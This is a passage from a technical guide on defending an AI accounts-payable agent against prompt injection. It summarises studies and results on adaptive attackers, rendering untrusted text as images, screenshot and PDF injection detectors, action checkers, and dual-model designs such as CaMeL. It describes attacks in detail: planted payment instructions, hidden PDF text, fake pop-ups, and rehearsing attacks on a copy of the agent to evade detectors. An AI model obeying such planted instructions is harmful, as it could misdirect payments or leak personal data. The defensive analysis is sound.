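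The benefit is harder to measure because OpenAI's post gives no attack success rates before and after the update, and Anthropic's rates compare whole models, which differ in much more than their training against injection. Training on text attacks may also protect less against instructions in images. Teaching a model to follow images more closely for legitimate reasons can weaken the protection that images have offered so far.

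Training can also make an agent too distrustful of documents. An accounts agent, for example, might ignore a genuine change to the payment terms. The company should run the same attack-free invoices through the agent before and after each model update, and count the invoices it handles wrongly as well as the attacks it follows in other tests.

### Attackers who adapt

OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The best-known evidence for this view is *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Milad Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defenses. In the original evaluations, fixed attacks had success rates near zero against most of the defenses. The team adapted its attacks to each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of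 the time. Three of the 12 relied on training the model. The experiments used text, and the trained models were much weaker than today's, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against a current screen-reading agent.

Anthropic's September figures show how much a better attacker can change the results for current models. For its coding tests, Gray Swan made a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The 40 scenarios and the models stayed the same.

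| Model | Attempts that succeeded, earlier attacker | Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5's resistance rate fell from more than 97% of attempts to about 9%. Even with safeguards on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in each of its 40 scenarios. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the older fallback model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. That is encouraging, but the classifier may have sent the most dangerous-looking requests to the fallback, leaving Fable 5.1 with the easier ones.

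Gray Swan built this attacker for coding, where everything is text. The 0.07% figure for computer use comes from the earlier kind of attacker and may not hold against a similarly upgraded one.

Anthropic considers the test deliberately harsh. The attacker practises on the same scenarios it is scored on and has 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and each failure risks discovery. This is a fair objection to reading the 91% as a real-world rate, but it is weaker for an agent built on a model that anyone can rent. A fraudster can set up a rough copy of an accounts agent, rehearse on it without anyone noticing, and send only the invoice that worked. The copy won't match the company's portal or system prompt, so some attacks that worked on it will fail on the real agent, but rehearsing costs little. The Gemini 4 Argon tests described earlier suggest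 a middle position. The model resisted attacks far better than the defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but attackers of equal strength still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

The company therefore needs at least one tester who can revise an attack after it fails. It could run the agent on a copy of the payment portal with invented suppliers, using the same model, prompts, fallback and approval steps as in production. The tester sees what the agent did with each poisoned invoice and gets a fixed number of revisions, say 20 per scenario. The scenarios should cover the same harmful payment actions as the model test, with the malicious instruction in the first invoice of some sessions and the last invoice of others. Because the number of scenarios limits what the result can show, 60 scenarios with 20 revisions each are more informative than 12 with 100.

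A test of an agent with an approval step needs to report both how often the agent prepared the wrong payment and how often the approver approved it. If the report gives only the second count, an approver who was careful during the test can make a badly compromised agent look safe.

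## Converting untrusted text into images as a defense

Models obey instructions in images less often than the same instructions in text, so an application could protect an agent by showing it untrusted text only as images. *Render Before Reading* bases a defense called Pictionary on this idea. Pictionary could help protect the accounts agent from instructions in emails and other material that arrives as text, but it adds no protection for scanned invoices and screenshots, which are already images and carry much of the company's risk.

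### How Pictionary works

Pictionary runs in the application, between the agent's tools and the model.

1. The system prompt, the user's request and the descriptions of the tools go to the model as text, as usual.
2. When a tool returns text, such as an email or a search result, the application draws it in black type on a white background. It does the same with any document the user uploads.
3. The application sends the picture in place of the text.
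4. The model reads the picture and carries on with the task.

In the notation of the matched test, the application replaces $M(S, Q, D \oplus A)$ with $M(S, Q, R(D \oplus A))$. The image half of that test therefore already gives a rough estimate of how well the defense would work.

The application converts every tool result into an image because it usually can't tell which results an attacker has influenced. Many developers mark untrusted text with labels instead, but an attacker can type a fake label that appears to end the untrusted part. With Pictionary, anything the attacker types stays inside the image.

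Long tool results have to be split into pages, with each page converted to its own image. On tasks with long tool results, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the user's task 90% of the time with text, 14% with one tall image per result, and 99% with several pages. The provider rejected many of the tall images as too large.

### Why text carries more authority

The researchers first tested models with harmless instructions. They wrote 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as replying in French and replying in German, and gave each model one instruction as text and the other in an image. They varied which instruction was in the image and which came first, and collected 420 replies per model. All six models favored the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. Kimi's ratio is imprecise because it implies that the model followed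 the image only about once in 420 replies.

*Render Before Reading* attributes this preference to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to do what users ask. This training mostly uses written requests, and images usually appear in it as things to describe or answer questions about. A model could therefore learn to follow typed commands but treat commands in images as content to read.

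To check this explanation, the researchers compared four open models before and after instruction tuning. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Instruction in text | Instruction in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5 → 26.2 | 0.0 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 → 69.0 | 0.0 → 4.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3 → 90.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0 → 57.1 | 2.4 → 4.8 |

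The rate rose more for text than for images in every model. But InternVL3.5-38B already had a wide gap before tuning, so tuning can't be the only cause of the gap. The later versions may also differ from the earlier ones in ways besides tuning.

Older evidence also suggests that training affects whether models follow instructions in images. In *Text as Images*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2023) moved users' questions about photographs into the photographs themselves. On one set of questions, the open model LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 61% to zero. A similar model trained on questions printed in images scored 55%, close to its 59% with typed questions. Current models can follow a lone instruction in an image, so the remaining difference is mainly a preference for typed instructions over those in images when they conflict.

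That preference may depend on how clear each instruction is. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models tended to trust text over an image when the two disagreed about facts, even when the text was wrong. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) distinguish how strong the evidence in each form is from how much weight a model gives that form. They show that a model can give images more weight and still follow the text. If conflicting instructions work the same way, an attacker might overcome the preference by putting a clearer or more forcefully worded instruction in an image.

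### Why images can also make models less safe

Research on jailbreaks often describes images as a weaker channel than text, which seems to contradict the case for Pictionary. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that FigStep, an attack that puts harmful requests in images, succeeded 82.5% of the time on six open models. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) found that typed harmful requests mostly failed on their own but succeeded substantially more often when specially designed images were added. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) reports that degraded images of text can also get past safety training.

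These studies test whether a model refuses its user's harmful requests, while Pictionary depends on whether a model follows instructions planted by someone else. In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to carry out the request in the image, and only the model's refusal training can prevent it. That training has relied mainly on text and may carry over poorly to images. In an indirect injection, the instruction in the image competes with the user's request. Putting text in an image can therefore make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request and also less likely to follow an injected instruction.

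An application should leave the user's own request as text. Converting it to an image would remove the request's advantage over a planted instruction and might weaken the model's refusals, although GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with plain images of harmful requests than with text in the jailbreak test described earlier.

### Results against fixed and adaptive attacks

The researchers tested Pictionary on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user asks the model to summarize a document and answer questions about it, and the attack is a planted instruction to do something unrelated, such as transfer money. In AgentDojo, agents use email, banking, travel and chat tools, and the attack arrives in a tool result. The tests used seven fixed attacks and ten models.

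The team tested adaptive attacks with two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. It pooled all the attacks they found, replayed them against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and counted a case as compromised if any attack worked. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first with text and then with Pictionary.

| Model | DirectInject, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | Banking, pooled adaptive attacks |
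|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 14.3 → 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 97.6 → 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 | 83.3 → 31.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 → 0.0 | 14.6 → 0.0 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 77.8 → 40.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 22.3 | not tested |
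| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 → 64.3 | 32.3 → 23.8 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 → 55.4 | 83.1 → 41.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 | 100.0 → 97.8 |

Pictionary never raised the attack success rate, but how much it helped depended heavily on the model. It stopped most of the adaptive attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none of those on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the improvement was about one case each out of just over 40. A company using a newer model that already resists most text attacks might gain equally little. Liu and colleagues found that protection also varies with what the command asks for.

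Haiku's 97.6% partly reflects the test's system prompt, which told it to act without asking for clarification. With the default prompt, none of the reported attacks succeeded, and Haiku often did not proceed when payment details were missing. The accounts agent's prompt should therefore allow it to stop and ask.

On DirectInject, one automated attacker's best text attacks on Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini stopped working when the text was converted into images. When the attacker searched for image attacks directly, it reached success rates of about 11% on Haiku and 7% on GPT-5.4 mini.

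Some of the measured protection may be accidental. AgentDojo counts a payment as a successful attack only if the agent uses the attacker's exact details. Including attempts with wrong or missing details raised the success rate of fixed attacks on images from 7.7% to 12.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Misread digits may explain part of the difference, and a model that reads images more accurately could lose that protection.

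### Comparison with text filters

The researchers also compared Pictionary with three filters on DirectInject. PromptLocate deletes passages it identifies as injected, DataSentinel blocks suspicious documents, and DataFilter rewrites documents to remove instructions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then utility, both in percent.

| Model | No defense | PromptLocate | DataSentinel | DataFilter | Pictionary |
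|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.1 / 98 | 82.1 / 94 | 64.3 / not reported | 32.1 / 88 | 3.6 / 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 / 99 | 85.7 / 99 | 69.6 / not reported | 12.5 / 87 | 3.6 / 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.4 / 96 | 71.4 / 96 | 58.9 / not reported | 17.9 / 87 | 3.6 / 99 |

Pictionary doesn't need to recognise attacks, unlike a filter, which lets any instruction it misses reach the model as text. It also leaves the document's wording intact, which probably explains why utility stayed higher than with DataFilter.

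The comparison used only three attacks, though, and the researchers didn't tune them against each defense. In the adaptive tests on the same benchmark, an attack on Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 50% of the time even when delivered as an image. The 3.6% therefore doesn't measure how Pictionary would do against a determined attacker. An application could also filter text before converting it, but the researchers left that combination for future work.

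### Accuracy and cost

Pictionary had little effect on customer-service tasks, where success fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points across three models. On a set of software bugs, Kimi-K2.6's success rate stayed at 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 66% to 56% and Haiku's from 66% to 57%. To edit code, these agents had to exactly reproduce the passage they wanted to replace. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the passage didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, although Haiku could retry failed edits.

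In *TraceLite*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss while trying to save tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna fixed 37 of 50 bugs when it received every tool result as an image, compared with 45 when it received text. It also used 65% more input tokens with images, partly because it took more steps. Their method keeps the three most recent results as text and converts only older ones to images. This preserved the success rate in their main test, but it would be a poor defense because the model would first receive a planted instruction as text.

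Pictionary makes individual tool results much larger. A typical customer-service result takes about 60 tokens as text, while one page image takes about 1,350 on Anthropic's models and 700 on OpenAI's. The cost of a whole task rose less, by 26% to 55%, because tool results are only part of an agent's input.

For the accounts agent, the worst errors would be in numbers. The researchers asked models to copy pages from AgentDojo and separately scored email addresses, web links and words containing digits. All ten models copied these perfectly from text. From images, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied them perfectly, but GPT-5.5 got 97.3% right and Haiku 92.7%. Many mistakes were in long strings of digits, where models miscounted zeros or repeated part of the number. The application still has the original text, so it can check that any account number the agent enters appears there exactly.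 This would catch copying errors, but not a fraudulent number in the original.

### Content that is already an image

Pictionary works by moving an instruction from text into an image. In a screenshot or scanned invoice, the attacker's instruction is already in an image. The model may still be less likely to follow it there than in text, but Pictionary can't add to that protection.

An attacker also has more freedom with a scan. Pictionary's renderer sets the typeface, size and color, so an attacker controls only the words. Whoever makes a scanned invoice controls its whole appearance and can add logos, boxes or fake system messages. Appearance can affect whether a model obeys injected instructions. When the researchers drew documents inside a mock page of search results, attack success fell by another 6 to 8 points on three models compared with plain type. An attacker might find designs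 that raise it, so the rates for Pictionary may understate the risk from scans.

The OCR test by Liu and colleagues suggests that a company can still benefit from giving the model a scan's page image instead of its transcript. The application could also render the transcript as a new image so that the attacker couldn't control how the text looks, but the new image would contain any OCR errors.

### Training can remove the protection

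Training can change models' preference for text. Training three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions rendered as images raised the success rate of instructions planted in images by 13 to 19 percentage points, even though the training data contained no attacks. The experiment didn't include the same training with text instructions, so some of the increase may reflect a greater tendency to follow instructions in general.

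This matters for screen-reading agents because developers have good reasons to train models in this way. An agent has to act on words in screenshots, such as button labels and directions on a form. For *AgentOCR*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to read their own history as compact images, which cut token use by more than half while preserving over 95% of their performance. Sun and colleagues found that models often skip step-by-step reasoning when a problem arrives as an image. They corrected this by training each model on the reasoning it produced for the text versions. Neither team measured the effect on injections, but both kinds of training teach a model to treat text in images more like ordinary text.

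Training could also strengthen resistance. *Seeing Through Conflicts* reports that models did better on web-agent safety tests after training on conflicts between high-priority instructions and image content. The improvement depended on those conflicts, not just on adding images to the training data. This approach could help with screenshots and scans, where Pictionary can't.

If attacks in images succeed more often in the matched test after a model update, Pictionary is becoming less effective and scanned documents are becoming more dangerous.

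### What the accounts agent should convert

The choice depends on how each input reaches the model and whether the agent needs its exact characters.

| Input | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, staff requests and tool descriptions | Keep as text | They need priority over anything a supplier writes |
| Emails and attachment names returned by a mail tool | Convert to images | Outsiders write them, and the agent mainly needs their meaning |
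| PDF invoices with a character layer | Send images of the visible pages only | This leaves out invisible text |
| Scanned invoices | Send the scan without a transcript, if accuracy allows | A transcript could make planted commands more effective |
| Screenshots of the payment portal | Leave as they are | They are already images |
| Page text or an accessibility tree from the portal | Turn off if screenshots are enough; otherwise test conversion | It can contain suppliers' text, but the agent may need exact control names |
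| Account numbers in existing supplier records | Have ordinary software copy them | A misread digit could misdirect a payment |

When converting a PDF, the application should render the page as a reader would see it. Extracting the text layer and drawing that would make any hidden text visible. The application should then upload the result as an image, because a PDF upload can also give the model the extracted text.

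For emails in Thai and Arabic, the renderer needs suitable fonts and has to place vowel signs and right-to-left text correctly. The company should check that the model can read the converted emails before measuring how often attacks succeed. If the model reads them well but still often follows planted commands, as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did, changing the model would help more than converting its input.

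## Detecting injected instructions in images

For scans and screenshots, where Pictionary can't help, a company can add a detector. This program looks for signs of a planted instruction and raises an alarm before the agent acts. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes input guardrails, which check what enters an agent, from output guardrails, which check what the agent is about to do. The last method in this table is an output guardrail, and the others are input guardrails.

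| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run OCR and classify the text | Readable instructions in familiar wording | Text that the OCR program garbles, unfamiliar wording, attacks without words |
| Ask a vision-language model about the image | Instructions that look wrong in context | Subtle pixel changes, requests that look legitimate |
| Measure image statistics | Unusually smooth or noisy images, in any language | What the text means |
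| Compare a PDF's character layer with OCR of the visible page | Text that a person reading the page wouldn't see | Visible instructions, and scans without a character layer |
| Check the proposed action | Steps that don't fit the user's request, however the instruction arrived | A wrong value in an expected step |

### How SnapGuard works

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, describe a detector for web screenshots that combines image statistics with OCR and needs no large model. The statistic uses the gradient $\nabla x_{i,j}$, which measures how sharply brightness changes around a pixel. It is large at the edge of a letter and zero on a blank background. SnapGuard computes the variance of its magnitude over the whole screenshot $x$:

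$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla x_{i,j}\|^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla x_{i,j}\|\right]\right)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pixels. An ordinary web page mixes photographs, text and empty space, so its variance is high. Du and colleagues observed that attacked pages tend to be smoother. Two harmless examples scored 17,360 and 16,822, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The team set the threshold $\tau$ so that few harmless pages would fall below it:

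$$P(\phi(x) < \tau \mid x \text{ is harmless}) \le 0.05$$

This gave a threshold of 4,450, and SnapGuard treats any lower score as suspicious.

A visual-quality score describes the whole page, so one line of small print on a crowded invoice would barely change it, and a plain but harmless form might fall below the filter's threshold. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of attacks on phone agents, found that how realistic an injected screen looked did not predict whether the attack worked, and concluded that filtering by visual quality alone is unreliable.

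SnapGuard also runs OCR on two versions of the screenshot, the original and a copy with the near-white pixels inverted. Pale text on a white background is hard to read, but it stands out once the background turns black. SnapGuard then searches both transcripts for four kinds of wording: prompts to click something, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link, and orders to override the user's instructions.

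SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks, but 49% without the image statistic and 57% without the inverted copy. Replacing the wording search with a general language model, Llama 3 8B, lowered the share to 37% and doubled the false alarms.

### What an F1 of 0.75 means

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones. It reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o prompted to detect attacks. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.50 for GPT-4o.

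A detector's F1 score combines recall, the share of attacks it catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The paper gives recall and false-alarm rates but not precision, which depends on the mix of malicious and harmless images. The figures below apply the paper's rates to 100 images of each kind, and the resulting F1 scores match the published ones.

| | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
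|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 66 | 55 |
| Attacks missed | 34 | 45 |
| Harmless images flagged | 9 | 0 |
| Precision | 88% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

SnapGuard therefore misses a third of the attacks and flags about one harmless image in eleven. For full screenshots, the false-alarm rate was 14%.

A company mainly worried about written instructions on invoices might prefer GPT-4o for its accounts agent, even though it is slower and has a lower F1 than SnapGuard. In this test, which included no invoices, GPT-4o caught 80% to 93% of attacks across the five kinds that use written instructions, while SnapGuard caught 70% to 82%. GPT-4o fell behind overall because it caught almost none of the other three kinds, which alter an image's pixels. SnapGuard caught 75%, 53% and 13% of those.

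Existing text filters did worse when Du and colleagues gave them OCR transcripts of the images. PromptArmor, the filter described earlier, caught 29% of attacks, and Meta's PromptGuard caught 7%. The OCR model took 79 seconds per image.

### Asking a model about the image

In *MPIDetector*, Li and Li (2026) gave vision-language models four worked examples and asked them to examine images for hidden text and other signs of manipulation. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 1,978 of 2,000 malicious images and raised no false alarms on 1,072 harmless ones. However, 1,000 of the harmless images were yoga photographs, which don't resemble invoices. The same model wrongly flagged 30 of 120 samples of harmless text, such as emails and comments, and that rate is probably a better guide to how it would treat business documents.

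Li and Li also report that SnapGuard flagged every harmless image, but this is weak evidence about SnapGuard because they tested a substitute. The substitute uses different statistics and flags high values, whereas SnapGuard flags low ones.

*BrowseSafe++* describes a small model trained to detect injections in screenshots. Its training pages came in pairs that differed only in whether they contained an injection, and the model was trained to score the injected page higher. This makes it harder for the model to rely on topics or layouts that usually accompany attacks. The detector splits a long page into overlapping strips to keep small print legible, scores each strip and a thumbnail of the page, and uses the highest score. The table compares it with general models prompted to detect injections.

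| Screenshot detector | F1 | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.93 | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.79 | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.38 | 6.7% |

The trained detector caught about 93% of the attacks and typically took 0.18 seconds per page. The test set has only four pages with Thai injections, too few to measure how well the detector works on Thai. Larger models might do better than the three general models tested, but they also raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra flagged about 14% to 15% of the harmless pages when given text versions of them.

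### Why forms cause false alarms

Legitimate instructions on a form, such as "sign here" or "pay to this account", can use the same words as injected ones, and the image doesn't show who wrote them. SnapGuard's wording categories could match an ordinary login page, where users enter credentials, or an email with a link to an invoice. Even without the image statistic, SnapGuard flagged 5% of harmless images.

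In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pop-ups that imitate routine security checks, sign-in prompts and permission requests. Nothing visible in these pop-ups is openly malicious. Their buttons lead to a page or file that the attacker controls, but a screenshot doesn't show the address, which appears only in the page's code.

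Zhang and colleagues tested their pop-ups on WARD, a trained detector that also receives the page's code when the agent uses that code. WARD had stopped every attack they tried with the openly malicious pop-ups from VPI-Bench. With the new pop-ups, attacks on a computer-use agent succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 92.0% without a defense. After they retrained WARD on the new pop-ups, none of the attacks succeeded, but WARD also flagged between 39% and 77% of harmless pop-ups. It had evidently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

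### Comparing a PDF's character layer with its page

Hidden text in a PDF is easier to identify, because software can compare what the file contains with what the page shows. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that does this in four steps:

1. Search the character layer for passages that resemble a short list of typical injection phrases.
2. Render the part of the page where the passage should appear.
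3. Run OCR on that part.
4. Flag suspicious words that are in the character layer but missing from the OCR result.

The tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, because OCR can otherwise read text too faint for people to see. It found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that contained them, including résumés and research papers. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers and took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

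The phrase list is a weakness for invoices because it would miss a second bank account, just as it would miss the extra problem in Howard's quiz. The company could skip the first step and compare all the text, but OCR errors caused all three of Murray's false alarms, and two of those alarms involved non-English characters. Comparing all the text in Thai and Arabic invoices would probably cause many more false alarms. It would be more practical to compare only account numbers, amounts and dates.

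Another approach looks at how the file draws its text, such as in white, in tiny type or outside the page. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) combined this evidence with the extracted text. On computer-generated PDFs that included forms and invoices, their detector caught 971 of 973 attacks and flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. PromptGuard caught only 25% of the attacks from the extracted text. A simpler text classifier scored perfectly, partly because it recognised marker words that the researchers' software had added to every attack. A vendor's detector could get a perfect score for a similar reason.

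Neither tool helps with instructions printed on a scan. If the application sends only images of the visible pages, as suggested earlier, hidden text in a PDF never reaches the model. The comparison is still useful as a warning about the sender.

### Checking the action

An action checker examines each action the agent proposes before the application carries it out. The checker in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes a different action. An action checker doesn't have to recognise the planted instruction, so it could work even if the instruction is in faint print or in a language that no filter covers.

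The main risk for the accounts agent is a wrong value in an ordinary step. The intent check in *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests whether an action advances the user's task. By design, it doesn't verify that the values are correct, the destination is authorised or the action follows business rules. Such a check might stop the agent from deleting a pending payment, but it can't distinguish a payment to a fraudster's account from one to the supplier.

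A planted instruction can also influence the checker. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) therefore argues that a separate model, which reads only the user's message, should check whether the user authorised an action. *PlanGuard* (2026) approves any action that exactly matches a list of expected actions, which a planner produces using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. But a request to process today's invoices doesn't contain the account numbers, so few payments would match. When the values differ, PlanGuard uses a language model to judge whether the difference is harmless. That model also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which the planted instruction may have shaped.

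Zhang and colleagues tested another checker, DeAction, which looks at the screen as well as the action. They used the home pages of ten websites, with and without a cookie banner. DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with a browser agent and 5 of 60 with a computer-use agent. SnapGuard and the other detectors raised none on the same pages. False-alarm rates vary so much between test sets that the company has to measure them on its own invoices and portal.

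### When attacks are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If a share $b$ of pages contains an attack, and a detector has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The following table assumes a detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless pages. That false-alarm rate is lower than any screenshot detector achieved in the *BrowseSafe++* test.

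| Share of pages with an attack | Real alarms per million pages | False alarms per million pages | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million | 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 78,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

The first row uses the share of attacked pages in the web crawl by Khodayari and colleagues. The second row divides their larger total, which includes injections from outside the crawl, by the 1.2 billion addresses searched, so it overstates the share. In both rows, a reviewer would go through a thousand or more alarms for each real one, and would probably stop reading them carefully.

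The last two rows are hypothetical. An accounts department is a more attractive target than a random web page, and during a fraud campaign many of the emails it receives from unknown senders could be attacks. If one invoice in 1,000 contained an attack, a company that handles 1,000 invoices a month would get about ten false alarms and usually one real alarm each month, and a clerk could check them all.

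A detector needs a lower false-alarm rate on screenshots than on invoices because the agent takes so many screenshots. If the detector flags 1% of harmless screenshots and each result is independent, a session with 30 screenshots has a $1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower because successive screenshots often look alike, but a portal page that triggers a false alarm may do so every day.

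### Monitoring attacks and stopping them

Zhang and colleagues also tested the defenses against attackers who know how they work. They gave an automated attacker a description of each defense and up to ten rounds to find a version of each pop-up that worked. After each failure, the attacker received feedback, such as SnapGuard's measurements. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent completed the attacker's goal, first with the fixed pop-ups and then with the revised ones.

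| Defense | Browser agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 → 80.6 | 24.3 → 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4 → 74.1 | 60.9 → 88.3 |
| WARD (2B version) | 87.0 → 92.0 | 91.5 → 96.1 |

SnapGuard did well against the fixed pop-ups partly by accident, because plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots pushed most pages below SnapGuard's threshold. Nearly every pop-up succeeded against the agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, when it was unprotected, so these rates probably overstate the danger to an agent that resists more attacks on its own. But real attackers can test their attacks on SnapGuard too, because Du and colleagues have published its code.

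Detectors stop many attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In a test reported in *BrowseSafe++*, a trained text detector screened pages for an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and blocked 95% of the pages containing the original injections. When an attacker could revise each injection, the attacker's success rate after eight attempts was 60% with the detector and 79% without it. After 64 attempts, the rates were 84% and 94%. The detector also blocked 7% of harmless pages and reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

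A separate detector can help even when it uses the same model as the agent. Across 15 models in *BrowseSafe++*, a model asked only to look for attacks flagged 74% of the injections that it followed while working.

The strongest argument for using a detector as a monitor is that failed attempts leave a record. If a fraudster needs several invoices to get past the detector, one of the first may trigger an alarm, and a clerk can then check everything else from that sender. This works only if someone reads the alarms. If the same detector were used as a barrier, it would let through the invoice that eventually evaded it, and the payment might be impossible to recover.

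The accounts agent could therefore send flagged invoices to a clerk, while the approver still compares every account number with an older record, flagged or not. If the clerk has time for 20 extra checks a month and the company receives 1,000 invoices a month, the detector can flag at most 2% of them. SnapGuard's way of choosing a threshold works for any detector that produces a score. The company would run the detector on several hundred clean invoices in each language and set the threshold so that the detector flags no more than 2% of them. It would then test how many planted instructions the detector still catches at that threshold.

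## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A detector doesn't protect against an invoice whose planted instructions it misses. Another approach is to assume that some planted instructions will fool the model that reads them, and to limit what that model can do. One model reads the invoice but can't click or type, and a separate model decides what to click without seeing the invoice.

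### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this split for assistants that handle private data such as email. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the actions. A reading model processes untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes as follows:

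1. The planning model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model requests a summary of that variable. The controller sends the email's text to the reading model and stores the reply as a second variable.
3. The planning model requests that the user see the second variable. The controller displays the summary, which the planning model has never seen.

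Willison allowed one exception, in which the controller may pass on a reply if it can check that the reply is one of a fixed set of categories. He also called his proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and worse to use, and because a single programming mistake that leaks text to the planning model would undo the protection.

The pattern also has a gap, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The reading model has to extract the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the email as planned, but to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms with a machine-checked proof that the split stops injected tool calls but doesn't stop injected content in a value that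 the plan uses. For the accounts agent, that value could be a bank account number.

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to close the gap. As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads the notes. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks how values derive from one another. Bob's address comes from the notes, so it counts as untrusted. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), each value carries tags for its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks these tags before every tool call. An email policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

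The fixed program gives the agent control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select among the plan's branches but can't add new ones.

This guarantee can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no extra policies. One agent included a summary of database records in its request to another. The second agent trusted the whole request, so it followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. A company that divides invoice work among several agents has to keep extracted values separate from instructions at every handover.

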